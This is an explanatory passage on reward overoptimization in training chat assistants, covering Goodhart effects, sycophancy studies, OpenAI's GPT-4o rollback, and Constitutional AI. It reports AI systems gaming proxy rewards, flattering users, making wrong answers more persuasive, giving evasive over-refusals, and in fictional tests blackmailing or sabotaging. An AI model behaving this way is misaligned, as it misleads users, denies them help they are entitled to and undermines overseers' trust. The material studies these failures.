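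Quality rises at first because the policy writes responses similar to those in the comparisons, where the proxy is fairly accurate. Further optimization leads it to responses that the comparisons didn't cover. The proxy's errors there needn't be random, because optimization favors high scores and a badly overrated response is easier to find than a truly excellent one, so quality can fall. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolating within the data and extrapolating beyond it.

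Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can happen. The learned rule may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to one part of a curve, or the relationship itself may change. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was designed for but read too low in a storm. More data from calm days wouldn't reveal this second problem, because the gauge is accurate on those days.

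If this is the cause, collecting new comparisons during training should help, since they would cover the responses the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the gold score increases by b × d × log k. In the earlier example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, two rounds would raise the score at the old peak from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption.

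The other two kinds of failure are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are related only through a third factor. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality in the comparisons. If the policy writes longer answers without adding information, the proxy score rises but quality doesn't. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. This raises their scores on two tests but makes each score a weaker predictor of the other. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, with wasted effort rather than a fall in quality.

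In adversarial Goodhart, someone with their own goals exploits the measure. The usual example is the story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A policy could do something similar if it understood how it was being scored and deliberately manipulated the score. Gao and colleagues believed their models weren't capable of this, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that were. Their largest policy, from 2022, had 6 billion parameters. Developers now train far more capable models, so the warning matters more now.

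The experiment did not directly test the four kinds of Goodhart effect separately. Independent normal noise can't be the whole explanation, because the gold score falls. The researchers attribute the rest to extremal Goodhart. This is an interpretation, but it fits the finding that b shrinks as the proxy gets larger, since a better model should extrapolate better.

### How much do more comparisons help?

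Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* and tested it with newer models. In their formula, the peak gold score grows very slowly, with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

The argument starts from the fact that, for large n, the highest of n draws from a normal distribution is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. A policy with a KL divergence of K can do about as well as picking the best of exp(K) responses, so its gain is at most √(2K) standard deviations. This matches the early part of the 2022 curves, where the gold score rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

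The comparisons set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and they give no information about any others. Only some of those responses, a share p, will be relevant to a given prompt. Even someone who knew the exact quality of all of them could do no better than choose the best. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, the two limits together give

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

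where min means the smaller of the two quantities. Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand is relevant. Then log(1 + 2pM) is about 5.3, and letting the policy drift further than 5.3 nats can't raise the limit. The allowed drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In practice this is hard to apply, because p is a simplification that developers can't measure directly.

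The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. They optimized against the proxies without training a policy, using best-of-n and a second method that reweights the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy scores. The second method approximates the best possible result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

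For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, the new formula, based on the square root of log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A formula based on the square root of M explained 80.3%, and one based on M itself explained 57.1%, so the peak score clearly grew much more slowly than the amount of data, M. The evidence for the square root of log M over plain log M is weaker, because plain log M explained 99.0% and the difference wasn't statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, the new formula fit significantly better than plain log M when the gold model's labels had no noise.

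If the formula holds, more data soon brings small returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500, but getting the same improvement again would require multiplying it by a further 4,000, to about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The theory sets an upper limit on quality but doesn't explain why quality falls. In the proof that the limit can nearly be reached, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons. Such a proxy is right on average about whichever response the policy chooses, so more optimization might stop helping but wouldn't do harm. Real reward models systematically overrate some responses. The theory leaves this out, so it adds to what Gao and colleagues found but doesn't replace their account of the decline.

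### What a gold model leaves out

Both experiments use the gold model's score as the measure of quality, so they capture only modelling error (the parsley in the restaurant example) and leave out specification error (the butter). If Gao and colleagues had used the raters of 2019 as their gold standard, a proxy that perfectly predicted those raters' fondness for copied sentences would have shown no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work.

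One of their examples shows how far a gold score can be from human judgment. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", which is the right answer. The best of 100 was about a tornado. The proxy gave it 0.90, much more than the sponge's 0.23, while the gold model gave it −0.34. This is overoptimization as the experiment defines it. But with 30,000 samples the proxy chose an explanation of potholes, and the gold model scored that at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the sponge. A person would probably call this a mistake. In the experiment it counted as an improvement. (Scores on a single question jump around, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many.)

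The gold model was also easier to learn from than people are. It used the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, and the researchers noted that the results might not carry over to human raters because of such similarities between reward models. It was also perfectly consistent, whereas the 2019 raters often disagreed with each other.

Aouad and colleagues addressed part of this by randomly flipping some labels, more often for closer pairs. About a third of the labels changed, and the peak still grew in roughly the same way. But these errors were random, unlike errors caused by a preference that most raters share, such as the one for copied summaries.

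## What has overoptimization done to chat assistants?

A company training an assistant for the public has no gold model like the one Gao and colleagues used to measure quality. It can ask people to compare versions of the assistant, which is slow and expensive, or train a second reward model and check whether the two models' scores agree. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did both for an early Anthropic assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

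### One set of ratings, two reward models

The ratings came from freelance crowdworkers who chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from there. In some conversations the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

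For the test, the researchers split the comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. They repeated this with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size.

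The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly when the largest model evaluated them. The KL penalty did little to restrain the policies because its weight was 0.001, so a policy with a KL divergence of 100 nats from its starting point lost only 0.1 points of reward.

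The score at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is expected while the policy has changed only a little, because doubling a small change doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence.

A gap between the two scores shows that the policy has exploited something peculiar to one of the reward models. Agreement is less informative. Suppose the restaurant owner had split last year's ratings between two assistants. The best cook's parsley appears in both halves, so both assistants reward parsley and give a high score to a menu covered in it. Both also reward butter, because the diners in both halves liked it. The test therefore misses any modelling error the two reward models share, and it can't detect specification error at all. Bai and colleagues warn of "correlated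 robustness failures" and don't consider the test conclusive.

The researchers also had crowdworkers compare versions of a later assistant from different points in training. The assistant improved significantly, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single replies at the end of existing conversations, while the workers held whole conversations with the assistants. Score differences may also not add up over several steps. If workers prefer version B to A 88% of the time, and C to B 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies they will prefer C to A 98% of the time, but real people may not. The researchers also suggested that the reward model overrated the policy's replies.

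### Refusals and advice to see a therapist

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies had given the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and had recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

Harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness, which requires knowing the answer. To be harmless, the policy only has to recognize prompts meant to provoke harm, because a reply such as "I can't answer that" scores well on almost all of them. Its harmlessness score soon reached the top of the range found in the comparisons, where the reward model had little data, while its helpfulness score was still in the normal range.

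The comparisons also contained few good replies to harmful requests, because the workers had been picking the more harmful reply. Suppose a user wants to poison a neighbour's dog. One reply names a poison and the other is "I can't answer that." The worker picks the first as more harmful, so the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. A better reply would have asked what the dog had done and suggested talking to the neighbour, but it wasn't one of the options. The conversation then continues from the reply that names a poison, so the next two replies follow a harmful one. The researchers wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it, which they informally called a "hostage negotiator". The reward model could learn from the comparisons what to avoid, but had very few examples of this behaviour.

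On harmful requests, this was a specification error. A flat refusal is the less harmful of the two replies, so the reward model accurately reflected what the comparisons rewarded. The advice to see a therapist probably involved modelling error as well, because someone complaining about a bad day hasn't asked for anything harmful, and the workers' choices on requests for poison provide little evidence about how to answer that person.

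Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. They also recommended asking workers to pick the best reply to a harmful request. An early attempt at this had confused some workers, who had to provoke the model and then reward it for not being provoked. (Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December of the same year, was partly an attempt to get rid of evasive replies.)

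### Wrong answers that read well

The reward models also rated polished replies too highly. The researchers tested them on a set of comparisons written by people, and the largest picked the better reply 86% of the time. In the three cases where it strongly preferred the worse reply, that reply was polished but misleading, and the better one admitted ignorance. One of the three questions was about how American presidential elections work. The better reply was "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer. Perhaps you can Google it?" The worse one explained the Electoral College fluently but said that it has 270 electors, when it has 538 and 270 is the number needed to win.

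These replies were unlike the machine-written ones that the reward model had learned from, which may be why they fooled it. But the crowdworkers could be fooled too. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. In another test, the trained assistant explained the origin of the word "gaol" and got some details wrong that most readers would need a reference book to notice. Bai and colleagues warned that once a model's errors become this subtle, raters stop penalizing them and training no longer discourages them.

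*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing. It used reading questions (from the QuALITY dataset) and programming problems (from APPS), whose answers a program can check. The researchers trained a model with RLHF, then hired people with relevant expertise and gave them limited time to judge answers from before and after training. For both sets of answers, they measured how often the answers were correct and how often the judges thought they were.

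The most informative measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judges accept as correct. The researchers calculated it only on questions that both models had answered wrongly, because the trained model's mistakes might otherwise have been on different, harder questions. As an invented example, suppose both models get the same 100 questions wrong. If the judges accept 40 of the original model's answers and 60 of the trained model's, training has made the wrong answers more persuasive.

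The paper reports that RLHF had this effect on both tasks. The models are from 2024, but the experiment is still useful because it distinguishes whether an answer is correct from whether it seems correct. Tests can show objectively that an answer to a programming problem is wrong, but the judges didn't have time to find the mistake. A reward based on their approval would be higher for answers that hide mistakes well.

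### Agreeing with the user

A reply can also win approval by agreeing with the person rating it. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them.

The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. When users questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized and sometimes changed the answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer, even with the words "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. The researchers also asked the assistants to analyze famous poems but named the wrong poet.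 The assistants could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" if asked, but they often accepted a user's claim that Sylvia Plath wrote it.

These assistants are now several generations old. The more lasting question is whether their training had rewarded agreement. To find out, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had published. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the worker's choice:

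P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in the workers' choices. If the replies differ in a single feature with a weight of 0.24, the formula gives 56% instead of 50%, which is about the largest effect the researchers found. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons not used to fit it, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

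Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the workers' choices. Workers also favoured truthful replies, but a policy trained on their choices could still gain reward by agreeing with a user who was wrong.

Sharma and colleagues optimized against such a reward, the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As they optimized harder, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding to each conversation a user request for truthful answers. Best-of-n gave more truthful replies with this version than with the original, so the policy could already write truthful replies that the original did not score highest.

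### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and a reply can either agree with it or correct it. Let p be the share of the reference policy's replies that agree. Since the best policy for a reward weights each reply by exp(reward/β), the share that agree after training is

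p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over replies that agree and m₀ is the average over replies that correct the user. Sycophancy increases if m₁ is larger than m₀ and decreases if it is smaller.

For example, suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing reply scores 0.2 points more than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters then prefer agreement only slightly, 55 times in 100. The trained policy agrees 23% of the time with β at 1, and 65% of the time with β at 0.1. A policy that starts out almost certain of the facts is much safer. If it agrees once in 1,000 replies, training with β at 0.1 raises this to about 7 in 1,000.

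How often raters prefer agreement doesn't determine whether optimization increases sycophancy. Under gentle optimization, the effect depends on the average difference in score between agreeing and correcting replies, so a few large differences can outweigh many small ones. Suppose raters prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. Most raters prefer agreement in most pairs, but agreeing replies score about 0.28 lower than corrections on average, so gentle optimization makes the policy correct users more often. Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter most, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

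Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This difference between prompts may help explain the mixed results of 2023.

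The researchers suggest that sycophancy comes from raters' preferences rather than from mistakes in the reward model. They assume this in their mathematics by analysing a reward model with unlimited data, but their experiment doesn't establish it. The experiment measured reward models' scores, not raters' choices, and a reward model may favour a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, which would be a modelling error.

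Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. A rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. If they are right, this affects much of the existing data, including Anthropic's, whose crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages.

### Agreement isn't always sycophancy

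Counting how often raters prefer agreement can exaggerate the problem, because users are often right. To account for this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The model then rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. On 299 test cases, the model's judgment of whether the reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

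They applied it to three collections of human comparisons: the Anthropic data (HH-RLHF), votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the alternative did.

| Data | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
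| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The preference for agreement was modest, and much of it was justified. When the user made a valid factual claim, raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by about 14 points. For wrong claims about morals or relationships, the preference depended heavily on the raters. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's workers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's participants slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

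This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the data are right, raters can reward agreement for good reasons, and the reward model can still mistakenly learn that agreement itself is good.

Information about the user in the prompt can also make a model more sycophantic, without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

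### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

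OpenAI's update made more use of recent data and of the model's memory of users, and it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small change in reward weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering reply, while the thumbs reward adds 3 points before weighting (the numbers are invented). If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, flattery loses 0.4 points overall and training discourages it. If the weight rises to 0.4 and the main reward stays the same, flattery gains 0.2 points and training encourages it.

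In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback. Users press thumbs-up just after reading a reply, before they have seen how its advice turns out. The explanation also fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, as these users do.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff who test models by talking to them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test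 results, despite the staff's concerns, and later said that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B test results were less independent than they looked, because the tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The test therefore had the same weakness as the 2019 comparisons, in which raters judged a policy trained to please them.

Judging by OpenAI's account, the error was mainly one of specification, because the ratings correctly recorded that users liked the replies. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for how much each change contributed. OpenAI also changed the reward instead of training for longer on the old one, so the episode doesn't show where a curve like those of Gao and colleagues would have peaked. The episode does show that user approval and quality diverged in a widely used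 product.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### Goblins

A later case at OpenAI was mostly harmless, but the company traced it to a particular reward. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. The models used the creatures in metaphors. They appeared even more often with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the investigation.

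ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, which was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its replies therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT replies did.

The instructions didn't mention goblins. OpenAI compared how its various rewards had scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and replies to the same task without those words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

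OpenAI doesn't explain how it built this reward, so it's hard to say which kind of error was responsible. If the scorer had learned to treat goblins as a sign of playfulness, this was a modelling error. But a careful human rater might also have found a single mention of a goblin charming and scored it highly. The trouble came from repetition across many conversations, which a reward that scores one reply at a time can't detect. That part would be a specification error, which a more accurate scorer wouldn't have fixed.

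The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy replies, but as mentions of goblins became more common in those replies during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions. According to OpenAI, a policy can carry a rewarded style over into other settings, and reusing its replies as training examples then reinforces the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

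OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, not to mention goblins.

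## Does feedback from written principles prevent it?

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI partly to get rid of the evasive refusals that its earlier assistant had learned from crowdworkers' choices. This largely worked, and the new policy was "virtually never evasive". But when Bai and colleagues trained it for too long, it began adding the same comforting phrases to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

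Written principles do have a clear advantage over ratings because people can read them. Sixteen principles fit on a page, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out what they reward overall. Changing a principle also doesn't require hiring anyone to rate new replies.

### From principles to a reward

After training on its own rewritten answers, the policy writes two responses to each red-team prompt, a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. The researchers then give a feedback model, usually a language model with no training as an assistant, a multiple-choice question asking whether response A or B better fits one randomly drawn principle. They rescale the probabilities it gives the two letters to sum to one and use them as the label. The reward model trains on 182,831 of these labels, one for each prompt, and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The policy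 then trains against the reward model, as in RLHF.

About 57% of the reward model's labels therefore come from the feedback model. People influence the harmlessness labels only through the principles and a few worked examples that the feedback model is given before each question. The feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated on 438 test comparisons the researchers wrote. For example, answers it gave a 70% probability were right roughly 70% of the time.

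### Kind words in every reply

With too much training, the policy became overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts. It also relied on stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no and explained why, then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

The wording of the principles helps explain why a feedback model would prefer such a sentence. Under one principle, the model should choose the reply that answers "in the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial manner". If two replies reject racism equally well and one adds a kind word, that one is more cordial. Under another, it should choose the reply that is "more ethical and moral", and a fierce condemnation of racism can seem more ethical than a mild one.

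In sample replies, the finished assistant appropriately tells a user whose husband hits her, "I'm here to support you". It gives the same assurance to a user who asks "Can you trust Asians?", where it is absurd, and adds a suggestion to seek therapy and advice on becoming an equal opportunity employer. As with OpenAI's goblins, scoring replies one at a time doesn't show that the policy says this to nearly everyone.

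The KL penalty did little to stop a habit like this. Suppose the starting policy ended one reply in 1,000 with "You are valued." An otherwise identical policy that always did so would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting policy. Anthropic used the same training settings as for its earlier assistant, whose KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, so the penalty would lower the reward by about 0.007 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply with the phrase scores that much higher if it wins just 50.2% of comparisons against the same reply without it.

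The repetition is a specification error, because none of the principles covers it. The harshness is harder to classify. The principles may have rewarded it, or the reward model may have learned to score firm replies above weak ones and then overrated replies firmer than any in its training data. Having the feedback model choose between an overtrained reply and an earlier one could show which explanation is right. Bai and colleagues attribute both problems to Goodhart's law, but they illustrate them with sample replies and don't measure when quality began to fall.

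### What the researchers changed

Bai and colleagues describe several changes that seemed to produce better and more varied replies, but they judged this "qualitatively", by reading the replies. They also collected 10,274 helpfulness and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons from crowdworkers across 24 snapshots of different assistants, but these don't show what each change contributed.

The simplest change was to rewrite the principles. Three of the 16 now warn against harshness, including one that tells the feedback model to avoid replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". A random draw picks one of the three about 19% of the time. The researchers thought the rewrite helped. A principle could also tell the feedback model to mark down stock reassurance, but someone has to notice that habit before they can write a principle against it.

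Using many principles limits the damage any one of them can do. One of the 16 is to choose the more "family-friendly" reply, which would be a poor guide by itself, but it is used for only about 11,400 labels. The researchers found, again by qualitative judgment, that the reward model's scores were more robust than when every label used the same principle. When they measured the effect of using more principles in the earlier rewriting stage, harmlessness scores didn't change noticeably. Like averaging over raters, using more principles can't remove a shared bias, and most of these favour replies that sound kinder or more moral.

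The researchers also kept the feedback model's probabilities as "soft" labels instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, and reported much better results. The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why. If the label gives reply A a probability of 0.6, the best fit is a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. If the label is rounded to 1, a wider gap always fits better, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even though the feedback model only slightly favored A.

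Soft labels stopped working when the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The model usually stated which reply was better in its reasoning, so the probability it then gave each reply was close to 0 or 1. The policy trained on these labels learned to give more extreme replies. Restricting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more.

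| Probability for the preferred reply | Score gap that fits it best |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |

With the tightest limits, no single label can push the gap between two replies' scores past 0.41 points. But preferences of 61% and 99% then become the same label. The limits also don't change which reply is rated higher, so they can't correct a feedback model that picks the wrong one. They may have helped partly by giving harmlessness less weight relative to the human helpfulness comparisons, which had no such limits.

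### When the raters' instructions changed

For the new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful, open reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Its older RLHF assistant had learned from earlier comparisons that favoured evasion. Under the new instructions, this assistant's harmlessness rating rose and then fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which its training had rewarded.

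Another measure supports this explanation. The researchers had trained a model to predict how harmful people would rate a whole conversation, from 0 to 4, with no penalty for evasion. On 64 red-team prompts, its scores showed the same assistant becoming steadily less harmful. An assistant that refuses more and more would produce both results.

The reward model could have predicted the old raters perfectly and still trained behaviour that was wrong by the new raters' standard. This is specification error, and it also complicates the comparison between the two methods. Crowdworkers rated the constitutional assistant as more harmless than the RLHF assistant, but only the constitutional assistant had been trained toward the standard the raters were now using. The older comparisons also came mainly from workers on Upwork and MTurk, while the new tests used workers from Surge AI.

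Developers can revise a written principle in minutes, but they still have to produce new labels and train the policy again. To avoid this, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) proposes pairing each training prompt with a randomly chosen set of principles, so that the policy learns to check and revise a draft against whatever principles it receives. Developers could then change the standard by changing the text the policy reads, but the policy could still satisfy the new principles in a way that nobody intended.

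### One general principle or many specific ones?

A longer list can cover more cases, but a general principle might cover cases nobody thought to list. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, compared the two approaches at Anthropic. The specific principles targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation, with four principles for each trait. The general constitution had nine principles, all variations on doing what is best for humanity.

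The researchers labelled the same pairs of replies under both constitutions and trained a reward model on each set of labels, so only the principles differed. The general principles worked for detecting these traits only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, where the general version was nearly as good as the other on some traits. It did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, which has no obvious bearing on what is good for humanity. On these, it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

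A reward model trained with the general principles on a broader set of questions also predicted crowdworkers' judgments of ordinary harmfulness better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then used it to train a policy for 500 steps, without any human comparisons for helpfulness. The policy was best after about 250 steps, when it was as harmless as an assistant trained with the original 16 principles. After that it became evasive. In a typical reply to a question about survival, it said it was "not designed to provide advice" on such matters and told the user to consult human experts.

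Kundu and colleagues attributed the evasiveness to the lack of helpfulness data. None of the nine principles mentions answering the question, and several favor the reply that is less of a risk to humanity, so a reply that sends the user elsewhere can do well under them. Adding 97,706 human comparisons for helpfulness, the same as the number of labels from the feedback model, prevented the evasiveness. The resulting policy was just as helpful as the one trained with the 16 principles and nearly as harmless.

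The predicted harmfulness score would again not have revealed the problem. The evasive policy scored as the most harmless of the three, even though crowdworkers told to penalize evasion liked it less and less.

A general principle also leaves more for the feedback model to interpret. Kundu and colleagues call this potentially a huge problem, because a model's idea of what is good for humanity comes from its training text and will vary with language and era. Developers can't easily tell whether the model is applying the principle as they would, even if the wording is hard to object to. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to state principles that match their behaviour, similarly argues that judges may disagree about a vague rule such as being "good and respectful", but should mostly agree about a precise one.

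But agreement doesn't prove that the rule is right. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes feedback from models as "low-noise, high-bias", the reverse of human feedback. A tired crowdworker may overlook or ignore a flaw in the instructions, while a feedback model will tend to apply a flawed principle the same way every time it is randomly drawn.

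### Do longer constitutions with reasons help?

Anthropic has since moved away from short lists. In January 2026 it published a new constitution of about 20,000 words for its assistant Claude (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, in Lawfare's podcast episode *Scaling Laws*). Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) contrasted the new constitution's emphasis on judgment with the earlier one's explicit principles. Anthropic argues that models need to understand the reasons for a rule because a bare rule can work badly in situations its writers didn't expect. Claude also uses the constitution to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on those rankings.

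There is good evidence that explaining the reasons for a behavior helps a model apply its training to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

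In those experiments the model imitated good examples, so there was no reward to overoptimize. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked even less well. They believe the reward model scored behaviour in such dilemmas poorly, which would be a modelling error. In other experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages it.

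Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well rules with and without stated reasons hold up against a reward that pushes the other way. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including being honest, avoiding harm and preferring certain cheeses. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one justified them by America's interests. The researchers used documents and examples to teach each constitution to a separate copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They then ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether answers followed the constitution.

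The models learned to choose the right cheese almost every time, but the gains in honesty didn't last. Lying on a set of factual questions fell after the documents and examples, then returned close to its original rate after training with the judge, possibly because a judge can immediately identify which cheese an answer recommends but can't detect a lie as easily.

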